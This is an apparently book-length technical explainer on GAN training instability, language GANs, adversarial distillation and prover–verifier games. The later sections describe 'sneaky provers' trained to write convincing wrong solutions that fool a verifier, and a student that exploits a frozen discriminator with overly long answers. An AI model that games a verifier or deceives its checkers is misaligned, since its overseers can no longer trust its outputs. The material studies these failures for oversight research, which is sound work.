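Here $\nabla_x D(x)$ is the list of 12,288 slopes, and $J$ records how each pixel responds to each of the generator's weights. The generator learns from the slopes which pixels to brighten or darken, so if they are all zero, it learns nothing, however bad the picture is.

In theory, the discriminator should train as far as possible before each generator step, because only the optimal discriminator measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this fails in practice.

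A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture produces outputs that lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within a space of 12,288. Real photographs also seem to occupy a very thin part of that space. The two surfaces may cross, but unless they line up exactly, a random sample has zero probability of landing where they do. A discriminator can therefore give every real sample a 1 and every generated sample a 0, with its output flat around almost all of them.

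Let $\epsilon$ measure how far a trained discriminator is from this perfect one, in outputs and slopes together, and let $M$ bound how strongly the generator's pictures respond to its weights. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

The bound on the generator's gradient falls from 0.11$M$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to about 0.001$M$ at $\epsilon = 0.001$. The generator can therefore learn less as the discriminator improves, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem.

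They checked this on DCGAN, an image GAN widely used at the time. After 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and over 4,000 updates the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. Even after 25 passes, when the generated pictures were already remarkably good, the discriminator easily told them from real ones.

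Maximising $\log D$, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in practice, does not solve this. The gradient of $\log D$ is $\nabla D / D$. Near a perfect discriminator, both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are close to zero on generated pictures, so the ratio can be large but mostly error. If the errors in the two are independent and Gaussian, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the generator had already converged. Updates from these noisy gradients made the pictures worse.

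Arjovsky and Bottou show that, even with an optimal discriminator, the gradient of this objective is that of $\text{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{gen}}, p_{\text{data}})$. The minus sign means part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term penalises implausible pictures heavily but missing kinds of picture very little, which favours mode collapse.

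### The Wasserstein critic

Much of the trouble comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals $\log 2$, its maximum, for any two distributions that do not overlap, however far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

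In their example, the real data lie on a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generated data on a parallel line at position $\theta$. The generator has only to move its line:

| Position $\theta$ of the generated line | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divergence gives no sign that 0.1 is better than 1, while the Wasserstein distance falls steadily.

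A network can estimate this distance because of a mathematical identity:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. The network that approximates $f$ is called the critic, and it can output any number, not just a probability. For the parallel lines, with $\theta$ above zero, the best critic gives each point a score equal to minus its horizontal position. Real points score 0 and generated points score $-\theta$, so the gap between the averages is $\theta$. The critic's slope is the same everywhere, so the generator gets a gradient of the same size wherever its line is. Without the limit on slope, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

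Arjovsky and colleagues reverse the usual advice against training the discriminator too far. They recommend training the critic to optimality, since a better critic gives a more reliable gradient, and they made five critic updates for each generator update. To limit the critic's slope, they clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can bring back vanishing gradients in deep networks. Gradient penalties later offered a better way to limit the slope.

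The Wasserstein critic helps a generator that can change its samples by small amounts. A prover writes in discrete words, so it cannot shift the word "seven" slightly or move a solution's answer gradually from 168 to 169.

### A single number for a whole text

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this by treating the text generator as a reinforcement learner and the discriminator's score as its reward. Suppose that a model $\pi_\theta$ writes text $z$ in response to a prompt $x$ and earns $R(z)$. Its expected reward is a sum over all possible texts, and the slope of that sum is

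$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,R(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains the score and the slopes of the model's own log-probabilities, which the program can compute exactly, but not the slope of the score. The judge can therefore be any procedure that returns a number, so a prover's reward can include a ground-truth label. Backpropagation cannot use such a label because it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope.

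A reward is a much coarser signal than a gradient, because the same number multiplies the log-probability of every token, including those that didn't affect the discriminator's judgement. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem with rollouts. For each token, they completed the text several times from that point, scored the finished versions with the discriminator, and used the average score as the token's reward. This takes many extra samples, and current methods for language models usually give the whole answer one reward.

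SeqGAN resembles actor–critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to estimate the reward that will follow. In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016), Pfau and Vinyals described a GAN as an actor–critic method in which the actor cannot affect the reward, and compared how the two fields stabilise training.

### What happens when four scores are equal

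Many recent methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The program samples a group of $N$ answers, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The groups below are invented, except the first, which contains the scores of solutions A to D from the earlier comparison of rewards.

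| Four scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.2, −1.2 | 1.17 | 1.28, 0.43, −0.26, −1.45 |
| −5, −6, −7, −8 | 1.12 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2.01, 2.00, 2.00, 1.99 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

When the verifier gives all four solutions the same score, whether high or low, the prover learns nothing from that problem. Only the KL penalty still affects its update.

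A very confident discriminator gives an image generator almost no gradient, but the second row shows that a verifier can reject every solution and still guide the prover, provided that it rejects some more firmly than others. In the last row, the difference of 0.01 may be pure noise, yet dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes the update as strong as if the difference were real. The $\log D$ objective in GANs has the same weakness when $D$ is tiny, because its gradient divides by $D$.

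A reward that includes the ground-truth label can restore a training signal in some of these groups. Suppose all four solutions score 1.0 but only two are correct. Under Kirchner's CGC reward, the helpful prover's rewards are 1, 1, −2 and −2, which GRPO would turn into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Under SRC, no solution scores above the average, so all four get a reward of −1 and the label makes no difference.

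A perfect verifier would cause the problem too. Once the helpful prover was always right, all its solutions would get the same top score, whether clear or muddled.

### The first language GANs

Yu and colleagues first trained their generator by maximum likelihood, the usual method for language models, which adjusts the model to give each next word of the training text a high probability. They then continued with adversarial training. They reported large gains over likelihood training alone on synthetic sequences, and better results than the other methods they tested on Chinese poems, speeches and music.

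Some researchers hoped that adversarial training would cure exposure bias. A model trained by likelihood learns to predict each word from the human text before it, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. A GAN generator continues its own output from the start of adversarial training.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) tests models by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely words. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. A low temperature gives better but more repetitive text. So if a GAN writes better sentences than a likelihood model at one temperature, the likelihood model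 may be able to match it at a lower temperature.

A fair comparison runs each model at a range of temperatures and plots quality against diversity. On this test, a well-tuned likelihood model beat every GAN considered, on both local and global measures. *Language GANs Falling Short* concludes that exposure bias did less harm on these tasks than the difficulties of adversarial training on discrete text.

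*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its model, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than the likelihood model across temperatures on one combined measure of quality and diversity, although the likelihood model's text appeared more varied on another measure. Overall, ScratchGAN's text was slightly more consistent globally but somewhat less consistent locally.

*Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) offers a theoretical reason for this record. The simplest possible language model, for example, picks each word independently. A discriminator might detect that "the" is more common in real text than in generated text, and training would then make "the" more probable. Repeating this for every word eventually gives each one its real frequency, which a program could have found by counting the words in real text.

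The argument extends to log-linear models, where the probability of a text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x))$ for some set of features $f_i$. The slope of the KL divergence that likelihood training minimises is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f_i] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f_i]$$

This difference also measures how well a discriminator that uses $f_i$ can tell model text from real text. If a GAN within such a family converges, it reaches the likelihood solution indirectly. The indirect method can be worthwhile for image models, which often have no easily computed likelihood, but language models compute likelihoods routinely.

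The two goals can still conflict when the model is too simple for the data. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of fitting human ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower maximum would give the data a likelihood of zero. The fitted model then puts about 17% of people at 100 or over, which is easy to recognise as fake. A lower maximum would produce more believable ages.

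### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A small model that imitates a much larger one is in a similar position. Ye, Dong and colleagues developed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a student against a discriminator that compares the student's answers with those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They compared GAD with sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which is likelihood training on the teacher's answers.

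The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. In a first pass over 200,000 chat prompts, the student learns from the teacher's answers by ordinary likelihood training, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. In the two adversarial passes that follow, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, GRPO turns the discriminator's scores into advantages, and both networks update. The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

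GPT-4o graded the results on 500 held-out prompts, on which the teacher scored 51.7:

| Student | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. The grades need some caution, because Ye and colleagues kept the version of each model that GPT-4o scored highest, among those with answers of acceptable length. GAD's answers were also longer, so a judge biased towards length would favour them. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens with GAD and 319 with SeqKD, while the teacher averaged 329.

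In a toy experiment, the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. SeqKD spread the student across all the peaks, as likelihood training did with the ages, while GAD concentrated the student on the peaks it could reach. This may be why GAD suits small students, though it makes their output somewhat less varied.

Ye and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to provers, comparing a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. They trained the first discriminator for two passes on the answers of a frozen student, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing extremely long answers, up to 1,300 tokens, that no longer resembled the teacher's. The student did not drift this way at any point in the run when the discriminator trained alongside it. Kirchner's verifier also stays frozen for thousands of steps,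 but under SRC and CGC the prover's reward depends on the ground-truth label as well.

### Generative Adversarial Reasoner

Generative Adversarial Reasoner, the hybrid system by Liu, Ye and colleagues, combines such a label with the judging model's verdicts on slices of the argument. The judging model first learns the task from verdicts by OpenAI's o4-mini, and joint training then lasts 400 steps.

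Liu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. They added the parts one at a time and measured accuracy on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
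| With a frozen, general-purpose judge | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With a frozen judge that learned from o4-mini | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With a co-trained judge, rewarded for agreeing with the answer's correctness | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| With a co-trained judge, rewarded for telling the sources apart | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| With a co-trained judge, rewarded for both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Of the 7.3-point gain on the 2024 problems, 2.3 points came from the label alone, another 2.3 from the fine-tuned frozen judge, and 2.7 from co-training. The frozen judge helped here, whereas in GAD it misled the student. The reward for correct answers may have prevented that here, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two experiments also differ in task, length and type of judge.

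The slice verdicts can also provide a training signal where the label provides none. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get the same reward from the label, so GRPO learns nothing from it, but some of the arguments may contain more sound slices than others.

Liu and colleagues also tried training without a reward for the final answer. The reasoning model stopped after three slices and learned only from the judge's verdicts on them. It reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, while ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers reached 56.3% after 16 hours. The full method reached 61.3% after 19 hours.

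### Keeping the scores apart

GAD's discriminator can be good at telling a teacher's answers from a student's and still give GRPO too little signal to train the student. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the discriminator's loss, which compares a teacher's answer with a student's but never compares two student answers.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 1 and −1. The Bradley–Terry losses for the two comparisons are 0.31 and 0.05, an average of 0.18. If both student answers scored 0 instead, their average score would be the same but the average loss would fall to 0.13. Cui and colleagues prove that, for any given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student answers score the same. Training the discriminator therefore favours equal scores, and GRPO learns nothing when the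 scores are equal.

Cui and colleagues measured the spread of scores within each group of eight answers in a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student. In about 8.5% of groups, this spread was less than 0.15 times the spread across all groups at that step. The proportion barely changed over 1,500 steps, so the difficulty persisted beyond early training.

Their remedy changes both the discriminator's loss and the advantages. The new loss term sorts the scores in a group and compares them with evenly spaced quantiles of a bell curve, centred on the group's average and with a standard deviation of 1. If $r_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest of $N$ scores, $\mu$ is their average and $q_j$ is the matching quantile, the term is

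$$L_{\text{OT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(r_{(j)} - \mu - q_j\big)^2$$

For four answers, the quantiles are about −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, so four equal scores incur a penalty of 0.71, which is then multiplied by a small weight of 0.01. The penalty is a squared Wasserstein distance that measures how the scores are arranged, whereas the Wasserstein critic measured the distance between real and generated samples. The program then changes the advantages to stretch the larger differences. It standardises the scores, raises their magnitudes to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, and normalises them again.

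With these changes, the share of low-spread groups fell to below 2%, and the rest all consisted of eight identical answers. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave the student a score of 50.19, compared with 48.44 for GAD and 47.06 for SeqKD. The loss term alone lowered the score to 47.52 after one adversarial pass, but the score reached 49.60 after two, ahead of GAD's 48.52.

Spreading the scores does not make their order right. The new loss term pushes two answers' scores apart even when the answers are equally good. Cui and colleagues show that the ranking became more robust to noise. With 10% noise added, the top answer stayed on top in 91% of groups, up from 80%. But a consistently wrong ranking would pass that test too. The better grades suggest that the order was often useful, at least for imitating a teacher.

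Kirchner's verifier has some protection because its loss compares correct and incorrect prover-written solutions to the same problem, and so rewards separating their scores. But the loss does not compare correct solutions with each other. By the same mathematics, it favours giving them equal scores, even though the differences between those scores are what should teach a prover to write more clearly.

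### Why adversarial training of language models now works better

Today's students and provers start from far more capable models. SeqGAN also began with likelihood training, but a modern student already writes some answers that resemble the teacher's. This makes the discriminator's task harder, and its scores are more likely to vary. GAD's results support this to a degree. Without the first pass of likelihood training, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator easily telling the student's answers from the teacher's. When only the discriminator missed its first pass, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below SeqKD. However, pretraining does not guarantee that GAD will beat SeqKD. In Cui's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 42.57 with GAD and 43.04 with SeqKD.

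There is little evidence that the KL penalty made the difference. Ye and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 and did not test other values. Cui and colleagues and Kim and Lee used the same weight. The student trained with the same algorithm learned to write 1,300-token answers, so a penalty of about this strength was apparently not enough to prevent this.

Cui and colleagues found that larger batches made little difference to GAD's score for the 1-billion-parameter model, even though they give more answers to average over. From a baseline of 42.57, the score fell to 42.31 with twice as many prompts per update and rose to 42.71 with twice as many answers per prompt. Doubling the answers also reduced the share of groups with a low spread, but only from 8.0% to 6.8%. Early language GANs used much smaller batches, which may still have held them back.

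A reward for correctness helps but is not essential, since neither GAD nor the three-slice experiment used one. Liu and colleagues did not test their full system without that reward, so its exact contribution there is unknown.

Co-training has the most direct support, since both systems did better with it than with a frozen judge. But it cannot explain the change since the early language GANs, because SeqGAN's discriminator also kept learning.

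Part of the improvement may also come from a change in how researchers measure success. The early language GANs lost to likelihood training when researchers compared quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. Ye and colleagues graded GAD and SeqKD only at temperature 0.8 and mainly on quality. At a lower temperature, SeqKD might close some of the gap.

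## Instability: oscillation and unequal strength

The two players can fail to converge even when the discriminator or verifier gives clear feedback at every step. In GANs, this problem appears even with only two trainable parameters. Prover–verifier training avoids the simplest form of it by freezing one player while the other learns, but the training still depends heavily on the verifier's strength.

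### Two numbers that circle each other

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) presents a tiny example called the Dirac-GAN, named after the distribution that puts all its probability on one point. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$. In this example a high score marks a sample as fake, so training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the score of the generator's output and adjusts $\psi$ to raise it.

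With a linear loss, the two players compete over the product $\theta\psi$. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator outputs the real number and the discriminator scores everything at 0. If both players take a step of size $h$ at the same time, each along its own slope, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h\theta_k$$

Suppose the generator starts at $\theta = 1$ and the discriminator at $\psi = 0$, with $h = 0.1$. The fakes are positive, so the discriminator raises $\psi$, which pushes the generator down towards 0. When the generator gets there, after about 16 steps, $\psi$ has climbed to about 1.08. The push is therefore strongest just when the generator should stop, so it overshoots into negative numbers. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the generator overshoots 0 again from the other side.

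Squaring and adding the two updates gives the distance from the equilibrium:

$$\theta_{k+1}^2 + \psi_{k+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)\,(\theta_k^2 + \psi_k^2)$$

Each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, so after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away as when they started. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but can't reverse it. Infinitely small steps would keep the players on a circle, but a step of any finite size follows the tangent, which leads out of the circle.

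If the players take turns, so that the discriminator responds to the generator's new position instead of its old one, they stop drifting outward. They circle the equilibrium in a closed loop without reaching it, and in this example their distance from it stays within about 3% of 1. Extra discriminator steps don't make them converge either. Mescheder and colleagues show that $n$ discriminator steps per generator step act like a single larger step of size $\sqrt{n}\,h$, so five of them would only take the players round the loop faster.

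The example is extreme, but the condition behind it is common. Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ordinary GAN training converges, at least from a nearby starting point, when the real and generated data spread smoothly through the whole space. Photographs probably occupy only a thin surface in that space. Even if the generator has reached that surface exactly, the ordinary loss doesn't make the discriminator flatten its slope in directions leading off it, so the generator can be pushed away again.

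### Gradient penalties and learning rates

A zero-centred gradient penalty gives the discriminator a reason to flatten. It adds a cost for steepness at the real samples:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so the penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$ and the discriminator's update becomes $\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h(\theta_k - \gamma\psi_k)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, each step removes a tenth of the slope before adding anything new. The players still turn around the equilibrium, but their distance now shrinks by an average factor of $\sqrt{0.91}$, or 0.954, per step. From the same starting point, with simultaneous steps, the distances are:

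| Steps | No penalty | Penalty of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.01 |

Another common remedy gives the two players separate learning rates, so that the discriminator can keep up with the generator. Mescheder and colleagues found that this did not help the unpenalised Dirac-GAN. If the rates are $h_G$ and $h_D$, the growth factor is $\sqrt{1 + h_G h_D}$, so doubling one rate and halving the other leaves it unchanged. The convergence proof for separate rates assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator moves. The unpenalised Dirac-GAN has no best discriminator, because increasing $\psi$ always improves it when $\theta$ is positive, and decreasing $\psi$ always improves it when $\theta$ is negative.

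The penalty also fixes this. With $\gamma = 1$, the best discriminator is $\psi = \theta$. A discriminator fast enough to stay close to that value pushes the generator in proportion to the generator's error, so the generator moves to 0 without circling.

The penalty's target slope of zero matters. WGAN-GP, a popular successor to the Wasserstein GAN, instead pulls the critic's slope towards 1, so the critic keeps pushing the generator after it has matched the data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that neither WGAN-GP nor the original always converges if the critic makes a fixed number of updates per generator update.

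### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined gradient penalties with a relativistic loss, which scores a generated picture relative to a real one instead of scoring each alone. They called the resulting model R3GAN. If a higher score means "more real", its discriminator minimises the first of these losses before penalties. The second is the comparison term of Kirchner's verifier:

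$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x_{\text{real}}) - D(x_{\text{fake}})\big)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big)\big]$$

The two losses have the same form but pair examples differently. R3GAN pairs any real picture with any generated one, whereas Kirchner and colleagues pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. R3GAN's generator also trains on the comparison, in the opposite direction, while the prover trains only on the scores of its own solutions.

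Comparing real and fake scores does not prevent circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample always scores 0, so the difference between the scores is the fake's score, and the players follow the same path as before. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty.

They also found that $R_1$ can fail in practice. Their proof covers only training that begins near the equilibrium, and real training begins far from it. On StackedMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations, training with $R_1$ alone soon diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's slope exploded on generated pictures, where $R_1$ does not penalize it. Adding $R_2$, the same penalty applied to generated pictures, made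 training stable under both losses. The relativistic loss then produced all 1,000 combinations, and the ordinary loss produced 693.

Huang and colleagues experimented on photographs of faces, starting from StyleGAN2, an established image GAN, and changing it in stages. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means the two are closer.

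| Version, after equal training | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features and training tricks | 12.46 |
| The same, with the new loss | 11.65 |
| The same, with modern network designs | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for less than a point of the improvement and the modern networks for most of the rest. The loss may have made those networks possible, since they trained without the usual tricks, but the table doesn't show how they would have done with the old loss. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues report that even with the new loss, training often fails if it uses a high learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) or normalisation layers.

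Kirchner's verifier has no gradient penalty. Its loss includes a small penalty on large scores, $\lambda V^2$, but this would not have the same effect. In the Dirac-GAN, such a term would pull $\psi$ back with a force of $2\lambda\psi\theta^2$, which vanishes as $\theta$ approaches 0, where a nonzero slope pushes the generator away from equilibrium. R3GAN's gradient penalty could not be applied to the verifier unchanged either, because there are no values between words over which to measure a slope.

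### What freezing the opponent changes

Kirchner's procedure has less need for a penalty because the two models never take small steps against each other. Each phase is ordinary training towards a fixed target, so the rotation seen in the Dirac-GAN cannot arise.

A sequence of rounds can still cycle. Suppose that both numbers in the Dirac-GAN must stay between −1 and 1, and that each player trains to completion against a frozen opponent. If $\theta$ is 1, the best $\psi$ is 1. The generator's best reply is −1, the discriminator's best reply to that is −1, and the generator then returns to 1. After two rounds the players are back where they started and have never come near the equilibrium. A gradient penalty of weight 1 doesn't change this sequence, because the best $\psi$ then equals $\theta$.

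In a prover–verifier game, the two positions might be two tricks. The prover skips a step, and a verifier trained on those solutions learns to catch skipped steps. The prover then switches to misreading a quantity in the problem. A new verifier, trained only on the latest solutions, learns to catch misread quantities but no longer catches skipped steps. Resetting the weights makes this forgetting more likely, since the new verifier retains nothing from training on the old trick. Kirchner and colleagues guard against it by training each verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds.

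With the SRC reward, which puts convincingness first, Kirchner and colleagues' results look more like progress than a cycle. Within a round, both the helpful and the sneaky prover steadily became more convincing, and from one round to the next the sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed. With the CGC reward, which puts the ground-truth label first, the number of steps it needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. This could be part of a cycle, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier easily tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A few rounds are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

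### How strong the verifier should be

Freezing an opponent also does nothing to correct a bad match. Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and varied the size of the verifier, which they measured by pretraining compute:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and degenerate text |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | Similar dynamics throughout the range |
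| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and verifiers that did not become more robust over the rounds |

One sample from the smallest verifier's training shows how bad the text became. The problem asks for the age of a girl's father. The solution begins with repeated promises to define useful concepts and notations, then turns the ages into sums of money and gives the answer as 385 dollars instead of the correct 45.

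Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, so the prover gains nothing by making them checkable. A verifier as large as the prover is likely to make the same kinds of mistake, which the sneaky prover can then predict more easily. They also can't rule out poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier at 1/1,000 and used it for the other sizes, which may have put the smallest and largest verifiers at a disadvantage. Because the prover's size never changed, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the verifier's own ability, and a verifier at 1/10,000 may be a poor language model whatever prover it faces.

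Within the range that worked, larger verifiers still did better. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. Against verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. Against verifiers with 1/1,000, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. When the prover was trained on the verifier's score alone, verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's compute gained most from repeated rounds, while smaller verifiers and one the same size as the prover gained less.

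GAN researchers usually choose a generator and discriminator of similar size. In both R3GAN and StyleGAN2, each network has roughly 25 million parameters. A discriminator that is too strong can leave the generator without a useful gradient. In the original GAN game, this depends more on how far ahead the discriminator has trained than on its size, and researchers adjust the balance by changing the number of updates. Anil and colleagues did the same in their prover–verifier experiments. On the plus-sign task, they gave the prover extra updates, up to 15 per turn, once the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 turns.

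Kirchner's equal-sized verifier failed differently from an overpowering discriminator. The prover kept learning and became accurate, so the signal had not vanished. But it learned to write for a verifier as capable as itself, which has little need of a clear argument. Hammond and Adam-Day found a related effect in a small experiment where the verifier had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) were the same apart from the labels on their points. They varied the verifier's width and depth. Compared with a prover that sent random messages, a trained prover gave the most help to verifiers that could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover's answers.

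### Whether training finds the promised equilibria

The equilibrium theorems for prover–verifier games describe where the players would stop, but don't establish whether training gets them there. Anil and colleagues proved that training does reach an equilibrium in one very simple case, the binary erasure channel. This is the flood-the-zone example, except that the prover can now mix honest reports of its input with blank messages. The prover still tries to make the verifier guess 1 whatever the input. In a reliable protocol, the prover reports every 1, and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives a report of 1.

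Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends 1 when the bit is 1, and $b$ the probability that it sends 0 when the bit is 0. Suppose both are ½. A blank is then equally likely to hide either bit, so a well-trained verifier puts the probability that the bit is 1 at ½ after a blank and close to 1 after the message "1". If the prover treats the verifier as fixed, the slope of its loss with respect to $a$ is $\log\tfrac12 - \log 1$, or −0.69. Sending 1 more often lowers the loss, so $a$ rises until it reaches 1, when a blank can only mean 0.

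A prover that commits first also has to account for the verifier's reaction. The more often it sends 1, the more a blank suggests 0, which raises the slope by 1, to +0.31. The prover therefore sends 1 less often and ends up sending only blanks. Training reaches the good protocol when the players move simultaneously and the bad one when the prover commits first, which is consistent with the equilibrium theorems.

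The favourable proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method for reaching an equilibrium in which the verifier leads, but it requires the prover to update much faster than the verifier, so that the verifier's updates can account for the prover's response. That method's guarantee covers only starting points near an equilibrium. Neither proof covers long alternating phases like those Kirchner and colleagues use.

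Anil and colleagues also trained small networks on the erasure channel. The frozen verifier had perfect precision and recall, even when an optimiser searched directly for messages to fool it. But they stopped training once the verifier reached those scores, so the result shows that training can find the good protocol but doesn't show whether further training would preserve it.

The evidence is weaker for language models. In Hammond and Adam-Day's larger experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, which typically changed about seven characters. The models trained for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes models on their own successful attempts. Two protocols did best, one that let the verifier question a prover over several messages and one that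 let it question two provers separately. Both improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

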